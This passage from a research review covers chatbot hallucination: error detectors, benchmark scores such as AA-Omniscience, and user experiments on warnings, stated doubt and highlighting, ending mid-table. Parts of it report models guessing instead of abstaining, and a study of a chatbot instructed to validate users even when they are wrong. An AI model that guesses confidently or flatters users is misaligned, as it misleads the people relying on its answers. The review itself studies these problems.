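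Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats. A chatbot that has learned a wrong refund rule will state it every time, so the entropy will be zero and the rule will look safe. Kim and colleagues tested seven detectors based on various signs of uncertainty, and these missed roughly a third of both semantic illusions and confabulations. When the models could answer "I don't know", the detectors missed half of the confabulations that remained. They gave their highest hallucination scores to replies in which the model already expressed doubt, where readers least need the help. Signals from inside the network did best on confabulations.

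### Checking and rewriting a draft

The last main method is to check a draft answer automatically. In one version, the model lists questions that would test the claims in its draft, answers them separately and rewrites any claims that fail. This can catch slips, but probably not a false rule that the model has learned. Kim and colleagues tested two methods that examine an answer after the model has written it, and these corrected a few semantic illusions and almost nothing else.

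A checker with access to outside sources should do better. Fan and colleagues built one as the judge for HalluHard. It breaks a response into separate claims, searches the web for each one in up to five rounds, opens the most promising pages and PDFs, and uses the relevant passages to reach a verdict. To test it, two postgraduates spent around ten hours checking the claims in ten responses about research papers. Its verdicts matched theirs for 97% of claims on whether the reference was correct, and for 87.9% on whether the source supported the claim. An older checker that read only search-result snippets managed 81.8% on the second question.

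The two postgraduates agreed with each other only 92.5% of the time on that question, so the judge is almost as reliable as people. It would still make many mistakes as a filter on real answers. The ten responses contained about 12 claims each, so a checker that misjudges one claim in eight will make at least one error per response on average, either deleting a supported claim or letting through an unsupported one. The judge also needs a source to compare claims with, so it can't check those that nothing on the web settles, such as claims about a company's unwritten practice.

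### A caution addressed to the model

All these methods take work to build, but doctors and researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tried simply adding a short caution to the prompt. News reports in September 2025 described the caution as a single line. In the study (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025, *Communications Medicine*), they gave six language models 300 short medical cases, each with one invented detail, such as a blood test or a disease that doesn't exist. They counted a hallucination when a model elaborated on the invented detail as though it were real.

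The models did this in 66% of cases on average. Adding a caution to the prompt that the information might be inaccurate lowered the average to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the models to always give their most probable wording made no significant difference.

This warning is addressed to the model, so it belongs with the model-side corrections. It takes almost no effort to add, and a one-third reduction is substantial. But the test covered only errors in which the user supplies a falsehood and the model goes along with it, so it doesn't show that a caution would stop a model from inventing a refund rule itself. Every case also contained an invented detail, so the hallucination rate can't show whether the caution made the models question genuine details too.

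### Wrong answers per hundred questions

The most current figures on how often models guess come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a test two months after Kalai and colleagues published their proposal. The test's 6,000 questions covered 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Its overall score applies the penalty rule with a threshold of 50%, adding a point for each right answer, deducting one for each wrong answer and ignoring abstentions.

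Artificial Analysis' launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Results have since improved a great deal. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy, and even so the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, gets 79% right at its highest setting. Its overall score, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, is 67, so it must give about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions.

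The same page gives a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is not the share of all answers that are false. It is the share of questions the model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer, as opposed to a partial answer or none:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

Fable 5.2 answered 79 of every 100 questions correctly and 12 incorrectly. Its rate of about 57% is the share of wrong answers among the 21 questions it did not answer correctly, so someone who saw only that figure might think the model was wrong more often than right.

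Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%. The number of wrong answers per hundred questions is the rate multiplied by the number not answered correctly. The page's summary doesn't give Gemini 4's accuracy, but settings of Fable 5.2 hold the top three overall scores, 67, 65 and 64. Gemini 4 therefore scores at most 64, which means it gets no more than about 65% right. At that accuracy it would give between one and two wrong answers per hundred questions, and even if it got nothing right it would give only four.

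The following table applies the same arithmetic to some earlier models for which Artificial Analysis has published enough figures.

| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 56 | 40 | 4 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 55 | 22 | 23 | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65 | 22 | 13 | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% |
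| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| Gemini 4 | v1.1 | 65 at most | 1 to 4 | 33 or more | 4% |

Which of the two current models protects people better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a missing one. Fable 5.2 scores higher under the test's own penalty of one point per wrong answer. A penalty of three points, which goes with a 75% threshold, would lower its score to 43, and Gemini 4 would score higher if it got more than about half the questions right. A penalty of nine points would lower Fable 5.2's score to −29, and Gemini 4 would need to get just over 5% of the questions right to beat it. This comparison is a little unfair to Fable 5.2, which might abstain more if the question stated the higher penalty.

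A low hallucination rate is not impressive on its own, because a model that never answered would have a rate of zero. The third-lowest rate on the page, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which is so small that it probably stores very few facts.

Developers could have trained their models on the 600 public questions. Artificial Analysis compared the scores of 86 models on public and private questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points, so developers don't seem to have done this to any significant extent.

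### What abstention costs

Yona and colleagues argue that if a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a cut-off, any cut-off strict enough to remove most of the remaining errors also removes many right answers, because the confidence scores of right and wrong answers overlap. Good calibration doesn't prevent this, because a model also needs what they call discrimination, the ability to tell which particular answers are wrong.

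In the studies the paper reviews, AUROC mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. Its simulation used a value of 0.71, and cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant losing 52% of the right answers. At 0.85, the same cut would still lose about 28%. The loss drops below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, and according to the paper, no method has come near that on questions that require knowledge.

Developers are reluctant to make this trade-off. On SimpleQA Verified, another test of short factual questions, Yona and colleagues found that most leading models answered nearly everything, including questions they got wrong, while the more cautious models gave fewer correct answers. None combined high accuracy with few errors. They also cite an attempt to train models to report their misbehaviour, which worked for deliberate violations of safety rules but not for hallucinations. This suggests to them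 that the model often has no internal sign of the error to report. They conclude that progress has come mostly from expanding models' factual knowledge, and much less from improving their ability to recognise its limits.

The Claude figures largely support this. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted more questions than Fable 5 and gave about two more right answers and two more wrong ones per hundred. Fable 5.2 then cut wrong answers from 24 per hundred to 12. If it had guessed as readily as Fable 5.1, its greater knowledge would still have cut them to about 15. So roughly nine of the 12 errors eliminated were due to the model knowing more, and only three to it guessing less. This estimate is rough because the question set changed.

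The change from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro is much harder to reconcile with the argument. Wrong answers fell from 40 to 22 per hundred, while right answers fell by just one. Either the newer model was far better at telling which answers to withhold, or the older one had been making wild guesses that any sensible cut-off would have removed. The second explanation is compatible with Yona and colleagues' view, because the first errors can be removed with the least loss of right answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still a long way from a 5% error rate, with 22 of its 77 full answers wrong. It may also have known more than its predecessor, which could have made up for right answers lost through abstention.

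Gemini 4 probably meets the 5% target. If it gets at least 44% of the questions right, fewer than one in 20 of its answers are wrong. It is unclear how many correct answers it withheld to get there. It answers at least 14 fewer questions in a hundred correctly than Fable 5.2 does, but it is a different model and might get fewer right even if it attempted every question. To find out, someone would have to make Gemini 4 answer the questions it declined and count how many it got right. AA-Omniscience can't provide that number, because it counts a declined question as not attempted whether the withheld answer was right or wrong.

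Several of the AUROC figures are also getting old, because they come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, which are generations behind Gemini 4. With a better signal, models would withhold fewer correct answers. Yona and colleagues acknowledge a rival view that models do encode which statements are true, and that researchers only need better ways to extract this information. They doubt it because methods that work on one kind of question tend to fail on others. Kim and colleagues' success with signals from inside the network modestly supports the rival view.

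The evidence supports a weaker claim than the one Yona and colleagues make. Abstention makes a model less useful, and the loss grows as the target gets stricter, but a developer who has been letting a model guess freely can probably remove many errors before the loss becomes serious. Yona and colleagues prefer that the model state its doubt, which avoids this loss but depends on how users respond.

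### What a test without users leaves out

Nobody in any of these tests had to make a decision based on an answer. In HalluHard, even the user is a language model, which asks natural follow-up questions.

The rates therefore can't simply stand in for the share of false answers that real users see. Test designers choose hard questions because easy ones no longer distinguish better models from worse ones. Fan and colleagues mention that the GPT-5 models hallucinate on only about 1% of claims in LongFact, a test on well-documented topics, even without web search. An airline's customers might face a rate closer to that, or a much higher one if the policy they ask about is obscure or recent. The airline would have to test the model on its own customers' questions to find out.

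The scores also don't distinguish between errors that a user would catch and errors that almost anyone would miss. A faulty reference is often easy to spot, because the link leads nowhere or the paper doesn't exist. Finding out that a real paper doesn't support a claim takes much more effort, because the user has to read it. On the research questions, web search removed 82% of Opus's faulty references but only 65% of its unsupported claims. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 77% and 30%. Search therefore removed a larger share of the errors that are easier to catch. Because people who check their sources would have caught many of those errors anyway, their harmful decisions may fall by less than the hallucination rate does, though the difference hardly matters for people who never check.

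The effect of an abstention also depends on what the user does next. A customer who gets "I don't know" from an airline's chatbot may phone the airline and learn the right rule, or may ask a general-purpose chatbot that guesses. The airline's chatbot would score zero points on AA-Omniscience in both cases.

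## Experiments with general warnings

Major AI products now carry a general warning, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The break-even formula, a / (a + b), depends on how far such a warning lowers reliance on right answers (a) and on wrong ones (b). Experiments should therefore measure both, but few do.

### Judging whether answers are true

The most encouraging result comes from *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), in which 419 people in the United States rated the accuracy of answers to general-knowledge questions. GPT-3.5 wrote three versions of each answer, one true, one with a subtle fabrication and one with a glaring fabrication. For example, the subtle version of one answer changed "white" to a "pale violet hue", and the glaring version changed it to "a brilliant shade of neon green". Each participant rated 18 answers, six of each kind,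 on a scale from 1 to 5. About half the participants saw a warning with every answer that the responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

| Type of answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Rated as inaccurate, no warning | Rated as inaccurate, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | not given | not given |
| Subtle fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
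| Glaring fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

The warning made people more doubtful of false answers and had no significant effect on how they rated true ones. If decisions followed the same pattern, a would be close to zero and the warning would be worth having at almost any error rate. But the effects were small. The warning explained only about 1% of the variation in ratings of subtle fabrications and 2% for glaring ones. People who saw the warning still failed to reject 68% of the subtle fabrications. Rating at random would have missed slightly fewer, about 60%, because two of the five ratings counted as a rejection.

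A general warning is the same for every answer, so its selective effect presumably comes from prompting people to use what they already know. Nahar and colleagues suggest that their participants, who were fairly educated and at ease with technology, may have been better than most people at telling truth from falsehood. They add that motivation can't help people detect errors unless they also have some ability or knowledge. Most people have some idea whether a thing is white or neon green, but Jake Moffatt had no such knowledge of Air Canada's refund rules.

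The set-up was also unusual. Two-thirds of the answers were false, and after each one the researchers asked participants how accurate it was, which doesn't happen in ordinary chatbot use. They had also told participants that the texts could include hallucinations. All this may have made the unwarned group suspicious too, so the experiment could understate how much a warning affects people who suspect nothing. But the accuracy questions also prompted the warned group to act on their doubts, so the experiment could overstate how much a warning affects most chatbot users, who are thinking about other things.

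Before rating each answer, participants could also like, dislike or share it. The warning raised the percentage of answers they disliked from 27% to 31%, again because of the false ones, but had no significant effect on liking or sharing. Sharing was the closest thing to a real action in this experiment, but participants shared only 11% to 15% of answers, so there was little sharing for a warning to prevent.

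### Changing a decision

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) directly measured the warning's effect on decisions. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students saw feedback under ChatGPT's name favouring the other and could switch. Students who saw a prominent version of ChatGPT's notice switched 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't see it.

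The title is stronger than the results support. The odds ratio, which is the odds of switching with the notice divided by the odds without it, was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. Given a switching rate of 15.3% without the notice, that interval corresponds to rates from roughly 8% to 32% with it. The notice could have halved or doubled switching, and a trial of this size might have missed the effect.

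The warning also had little switching to prevent. On average, the students moved 0.15 of the way towards the advice, about half the 0.30 average in earlier research on advice-taking. Kıyak and colleagues conclude that the students' trust in ChatGPT was already so low that further cautions have little effect. That is plausible for medical students who have just committed to a diagnosis, but we can learn little from it about customers who ask a chatbot because they have no answer of their own.

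The most serious limitation is that the cases were deliberately ambiguous. Each included signs of both diagnoses, so ChatGPT's advice was not clearly wrong, and a student who followed it was not clearly overrelying on it. The trial measures openness to a second opinion and can't supply a or b. The notice may have made students think more. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned students explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.059).

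In one experiment in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 writers had to acknowledge a pop-up before editing a paragraph that AI had written to express their views, and again before choosing between that paragraph and their own. Some pop-ups warned of changes that writers disliked, such as AI's tendency to make political opinions seem more extreme. Others mentioned welcome changes, such as clearer writing, or both kinds. Without a pop-up, writers edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI's version 57.8% of the time. None of the pop-ups reliably changed either figure, and a low starting point can't explain this. Nobody could have missed the pop-ups, though some writers may have clicked through without reading them. However, the warning was about distorted opinions, which writers may not have minded as much as they would mind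 a false fact.

### Good advice and bad advice

To measure a and b, an experiment needs advice that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and a record of what people would have answered without it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) reports an experiment with both. Its 400 participants answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. Two questions were difficult logical-reasoning problems from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The advice on these was right about half the time. For the other two questions, participants estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed jar.

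The researchers compared plain advice with three alternatives. One added a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Another highlighted words for which the model's uncertainty was high. The third gave the reasoning but left participants to work out which answer it supported.

Bo and colleagues counted only cases in which the advice conflicted with the participant's first answer, since someone who already agrees with the advice has no decision to make. They then calculated how often people adopted good advice and how often they resisted bad advice. Their summary measure is

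appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice taken / share of bad advice taken

A ratio of 1 means that people follow advice equally often whether it is good or bad. These are the results for the LSAT questions:

| Form of advice | Good advice taken | Bad advice resisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 |
| With highlighting | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.35 |
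| Answer left implicit | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.54 |

The disclaimer produced the best ratio and was the only intervention to improve it significantly (p = 0.04). It was also the only one that seemed to help people both take good advice and resist bad advice, but the increase in good advice taken, from 0.66 to 0.71, could easily be chance, and the increase in resistance to bad advice was borderline significant (p = 0.05). If the disclaimer really did both, it would be worth showing however accurate the model was. However, one ratio with a p-value of 0.04, among 36 comparisons across the two tasks, is weak evidence for a general rule.

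Participants got 36.0% of the LSAT questions right alone and 46.1% after the advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen the correct answer when either their own or the advised one was right. Despite the gain, none of the interventions changed final accuracy significantly either. This is partly because resisting bad advice counts as a success even when the participant's own answer is also wrong, as it often was on questions this hard.

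Participants also could not follow the disclaimer's advice to verify the information, because the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources. The experiment therefore measures whether a notice makes people more sceptical, but not the effect of any checking it prompts. A real user who looked something up after seeing the notice might benefit more from it.

On the jar questions, the disclaimer raised the ratio slightly, but not significantly. Bo and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advised number. When they counted a move of more than halfway as reliance, the disclaimer raised resistance to bad advice from 0.39 to 0.47, but lowered the use of good advice from 0.80 to 0.74. Neither change was significant, and together they look like a general shift towards people's own guesses, whether the advice was good or bad. Doubt may have been more selective in the LSAT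 task because people can check an argument by thinking it through, whereas many of the beans in a jar are hidden, but two questions of each kind are too few to be sure.

Highlighting was meant to be selective, but on the LSAT it worked more like a general warning, lowering reliance on bad advice by 18 percentage points and on good advice by 14. Its break-even error rate is therefore 14/32, or about 44%. Half the advice in the experiment was wrong, so highlighting slightly improved decisions overall. If only 10% of the disputed advice had been wrong, highlighting would have reduced the share of correct decisions about it from 64% to 53%.

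The 44% break-even rate is very uncertain because the 14-point fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). If the true fall were seven points, the break-even rate would be 28%, and if there were no fall, highlighting would be worthwhile at any error rate. Even with the 14-point fall, the break-even rate would be only about 7% if following bad advice were ten times as harmful as missing good advice.

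These rates also refer to advice that people dispute, which is wrong more often than advice in general. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10% of 1,000 questions and people get 36% right on their own, as they did here. They would disagree with about 576 right answers and at most 100 wrong ones, so up to 15% of the disputed advice would be wrong, which is still far below 44%.

The choice of which words to highlight probably made matters worse. Words appeared in red if GPT-4o had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if it was below about 61%. A low probability can mean that the model is uncertain about a fact, but also that several other words would have fit equally well. Participants knew that the colours stood for uncertainty, but not how the researchers had measured it. They rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice, and it gave them less confidence.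 Their confidence in their own answers also rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones.

### Less trust, but similar influence

A longer warning can explain why AI makes mistakes. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested one in two experiments. In the first, 603 Americans read an article. Most read a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up benefiting everyone. ChatGPT had drafted this article, and most of its readers knew that. Some first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems pick up human biases and make things up. Others saw ChatGPT's short notice after the article. Everyone then rated their agreement with seven statements about trickle-down economics.

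The passage lowered people's trust in AI-generated information in general, but it didn't significantly reduce their agreement with the article's claims. The short notice changed neither. For each warning, the agreement scores were nearly six times as likely if the warning had no effect as if it had one, which is moderate evidence that neither warning affected agreement.

The second experiment, with 620 people, resembled hallucination more closely because the article contained invented evidence, such as a fictitious professor at a fictitious conference reporting a 30% rise in innovation. Readers saw a longer warning that AI can invent statistics, quotes and studies. Trust fell again. Agreement with the claims also fell, by a quarter of a standard deviation, but not quite significantly (p = 0.07). Blanchard and colleagues say the study shows a "clear dissociation" between knowing about AI's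 limits and resisting its claims. That fits the first experiment well, but in the second the warning may also have modestly reduced agreement with the claims.

Correcting the article afterwards did reduce agreement significantly, by 0.36 of a standard deviation, but this effect was not significantly larger than the warning's. The correction was a 77-word note that said fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and outlined the main criticisms of the theory. People who got both the warning and the correction agreed with the claims about as much as people who had never seen the misleading article.

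Spearing and colleagues suggest that warned readers distrusted the source but didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with its arguments. They learned this from the correction. A company can issue such a correction only once it knows that a particular answer is false, and at that point it should also fix the answer. Corrections are therefore most useful for people who have already received a false answer.

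This study can't show how the warning affects reliance on accurate information, because none of the AI articles were accurate. People may also agree that tax cuts benefit society for reasons unrelated to the article they read.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in live conversations. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that researchers had instructed to take the user's side. Some saw a banner above the chat saying that the chatbot was AI, which had no detectable effect. Others saw a banner warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and one version of this warning added a sentence about the harm this does. Both versions lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but neither significantly changed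 how right users thought they were or whether they meant to repair the relationship.

The gap is less clear than the title suggests. The longest banner reduced users' belief that they were in the right by 0.09 of a standard deviation, and their trust in the chatbot's performance by a statistically significant 0.11. These effects are too similar to conclude that one exists and the other doesn't. Users' intentions to apologise or make amends, however, hardly changed. The study is about flattery, which may affect people's feelings in a way that a wrong refund rule doesn't, and Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether notices about hallucination have the same limits.

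### Teaching people what not to ask

Another option is to influence people before they ask a question. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university degree. One group watched an animation of just under four minutes about using ChatGPT for health questions, another looked at seven images with the same content, and a control group saw a poster on healthy eating. Participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions, from 1 ("definitely avoid") to 5 ("definitely try").

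For questions that normally need a clinician, such as whether an uncle should take corticosteroids for gout, the average score was 3.12 in the control group, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. For general questions, such as what gout is, all three groups averaged about 3.9. The images and the animation also lowered trust in ChatGPT, but people didn't become warier of every question. Unlike a notice under the chat window, the material had shown them which questions were risky.

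In terms of expected harm, this reduces N, the number of answers people use, for questions where the average loss c is high. It also means people miss correct answers to those questions, and the trial couldn't measure how many because nobody received an answer from ChatGPT. Participants stated their intentions within minutes of a lesson that included examples of questions to avoid, so some may have been repeating what they had just learned. Ayre and colleagues acknowledge that people may not act on their intentions, and that those scrolling through social media might not finish the animation.

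Education is less promising once users have a false answer in front of them. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI-literacy lesson didn't reduce overreliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. People with much longer training can still be misled. In a trial that NEJM Clinician summarises, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI-literacy programme worked through six fictitious cases. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those with error-free suggestions. Because all 44 had taken the programme, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

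### Why the results differ

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. Their table of studies omits the experiment most favourable to warnings, by Nahar and colleagues, but adding it would only make the results more mixed.

The results probably conflict partly because participants judge an answer in some experiments and have to act in others. The best evidence comes from studies that measured both in the same people. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, warned participants rated false answers lower but didn't share them significantly less. People rating accuracy are already thinking about it, while people with a task to finish may believe the warning and still prefer to get on with the task. This can't be the whole explanation, because the disclaimer still seemed to help the LSAT participants, who had to choose an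 answer with money at stake.

A warning also can't prevent much reliance where there is little to begin with. Without a warning, participants took bad LSAT advice 56% of the time, while the medical students took ChatGPT's advice only about 15% of the time. But high reliance doesn't guarantee that a warning will work, as the writers who kept choosing the AI's paragraphs show.

Whether people can act on their doubt seems to explain more. General warnings seemed to work best on common knowledge and logic problems, where a suspicious reader can find the error by thinking harder. They seemed to work less well on economic claims that readers couldn't assess and on beans they couldn't see. This is only a conjecture, because the experiments differed in many other ways and none varied people's knowledge while holding the rest constant. If it is right, general warnings help least when people ask a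 chatbot about something they know nothing about, unless the warning gets them to look elsewhere.

### Do people stop noticing?

Many researchers expect general warnings to lose whatever effect they have through habituation, which means that people stop noticing things they see all the time. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) blames habituation for the failure of AI disclaimers, based on a survey of 52 people. They read short passages with a disclaimer at the top, at the end or not at all, and rated how much it had influenced them. The disclaimer's position made no significant difference. In passages about AI, a banner at the top scored 3.11 out of 5 for influence, while passages with no disclaimer scored 3.12. Todkar treats this similarity as a sign of habituation.

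The survey can't test the idea because it didn't vary how often people had seen a disclaimer. The 3.12 is also a reason to be cautious about the method, since participants reported being moderately influenced by a disclaimer that wasn't there.

Other fields have better evidence. According to *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), activity in the brain's visual processing centre falls when people see the same computer-security warning repeatedly. Attention recovers after a break, and changing the warning's appearance slows the decline. People who learn to ignore warnings in one program may also ignore them in another. Hospital software that issues too many alerts causes a similar problem, known as "alert fatigue", which *Project Hermes* (2026) describes as well documented.

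We can reasonably expect the same of chatbots, though the comparison isn't exact. Security warnings and hospital alerts often interrupt people, at least at first, while a line of small print under a chat window doesn't. Many users may never have noticed that line, so changing its colour from time to time might help them more than it helps people who have read it many times.

None of the experiments with AI notices lasted long enough to show whether their effect fades. Participants in *Fakes of Varying Shades* saw the warning 18 times in about a quarter of an hour, and those in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* saw the disclaimer with four pieces of advice. Bo and colleagues hypothesize that disclaimers work best for new users and in short interactions. Even 60 days may be too short. In a study of that length in *Project Hermes*, users of a wearable health system answered 78% of its occasional questions,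 but the researchers warn that the rate might drop over months or years.

Another problem with short experiments is that their control groups have usually seen AI notices before. About half the participants in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* used a chatbot at least once a week. Kıyak and colleagues and Spearing and colleagues both added a warning in ChatGPT's own wording and found no effect. This may be because people had stopped noticing the wording, or because they already knew the information in it. A fresh design could help only in the first case.

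Users may also have good reason to discount a notice. If 10% of answers are wrong, nine out of ten notices appear beside a right answer, and if 2% are wrong, 49 out of 50 do. Someone who checks a few dozen answers and finds no errors has correctly learned that the system is usually right. If they then ignored the notice, it would look like habituation but would really be complacency. To separate the two, researchers would have to randomly assign both the notice and the system's error rate, follow people for months, and record their decisions.

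Bo and colleagues suggest showing the disclaimer only when errors are especially likely. This would reduce false alarms, but the system would first have to identify when it is likely to be wrong, which it must also do to abstain well.

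## Experiments with cues tied to a particular answer

An answer-specific cue can be worth showing even if the system is usually right, because the break-even formula uses the error rate among the answers that carry the cue. Suppose a cue breaks even when 26% of those answers are false. If 10% of a chatbot's answers are false, showing the cue on every answer would do more harm than good, but showing it only on a selection in which 40% are false would help.

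### Stated doubt

A model can express uncertainty in its answers. Blanchard and colleagues review an experiment that tested two ways of doing this. Its 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up anywhere. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. For one of these groups, half the answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For another, the doubt was impersonal, as in "It's not clear, but it seems like".

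People got 63.9% of the questions right when the AI never expressed doubt, 72.8% when it expressed doubt in the first person, and 67.9% when it expressed doubt impersonally. The gain from impersonal doubt could be due to chance.

The researchers randomised which answers came with an expression of doubt, so it did not indicate which ones were wrong. The results therefore show how people respond to the expression of doubt itself.

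| Wording of the doubt | Right answers accepted, without doubt | Right answers accepted, with doubt | Wrong answers accepted, without doubt | Wrong answers accepted, with doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 56.4% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 67.2% | 52.0% |

First-person doubt lowered reliance on wrong answers by 8.4 percentage points and on right answers by 3.0, so its break-even rate is 3.0/11.4, or about 26%. The rate for impersonal doubt is about 43%. Both rates are rough estimates because they come from an exploratory analysis of fewer than 100 people per group.

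Doubt placed at random can still be selective, probably because it led some people to check, and a user whose search confirms a right answer loses only time. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34.1% of the doubtful answers and 23.0% of the others.

There was no sign here that stating doubt about some answers led users to assume the others were reliable. The impersonal group accepted 67.2% of the wrong answers that came without doubt, compared with 67.0% among people whose AI never expressed doubt.

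The group with no AI got 74.2% of the questions right, so even the better wording only roughly offset the harm from an AI that was wrong half the time. First-person doubt also lowered people's average willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, so a company might well choose a weaker wording.

Exact wording can matter a great deal. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% on "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% on "I'm completely sure it's". Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase, but a gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance. These participants could look the answer up instead, so they lost little by rejecting a doubtful one. In the medical experiment, people had to answer yes or no, and a doubtful answer may still have been the best information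 they had.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Outside an experiment, a developer would want a model to express doubt when it is likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, examined how much of a model's uncertainty is conveyed to its users. They calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. They then showed people the model's explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

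The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about their errors that the explanations did not convey.

In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence, and people adjusted their estimates accordingly. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, because nobody used a system whose wording followed its confidence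 throughout.

Better estimates did not lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and matched wording did not make these more accurate. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects and could rely only on their own knowledge and the model's explanation, so knowing which answers to doubt didn't help them choose better ones. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

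### Highlighting a doubtful number

A cue can also point to the part of an answer that needs checking. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked people which of two sport utility vehicles was better for a delivery business. The right answer was always the one with more cargo space for its length.

In the first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on GPT-3.5. The AI tool cut the average time per choice from 3.4 minutes to 1.6, and the two groups were about equally accurate on four routine comparisons. On the fifth, the tool tended to give a Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Only 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of search engine users. Yet the two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally.

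In the second experiment, 120 people used an AI tool to make three comparisons. In the last one, the tool usually gave wrong figures at first. Without highlighting, 26% of people chose correctly in that comparison. This rose to 53% when the tool marked in red any number to which the model had assigned a probability of 50% or less, and to 58% when it also marked the other numbers in green. Accuracy on the two routine comparisons was high in all three groups, so the highlighting doesn't seem to have caused many wrong answers there.

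The search logs show why. Among participants who asked the tool for the whole comparison in their first query, highlighting prompted many useful checks and a few unnecessary ones. Without highlighting, only two of 19 asked a meaningful follow-up question, both when the answer was right and when it was wrong. With highlighting, five of 24 did so after a right answer and 15 of 31 after a wrong one.

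This is a much better result than Bo and colleagues found on the LSAT, where highlighting words reduced people's reliance on good advice almost as much as on bad advice. The vehicle buyers had an advantage because they could search again. A low probability is also less ambiguous when it is attached to a number than to an ordinary word.

However, the researchers had made checking unusually effective. They gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first one in the last comparison, so people who asked again could get the right figure from the same tool. A real model that confuses two measurements may well confuse them again. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to a well-placed highlight, but they would probably gain less from asking a real model again.

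### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Chatbots usually explain their answers and often add links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of explanations and links. Its 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
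|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
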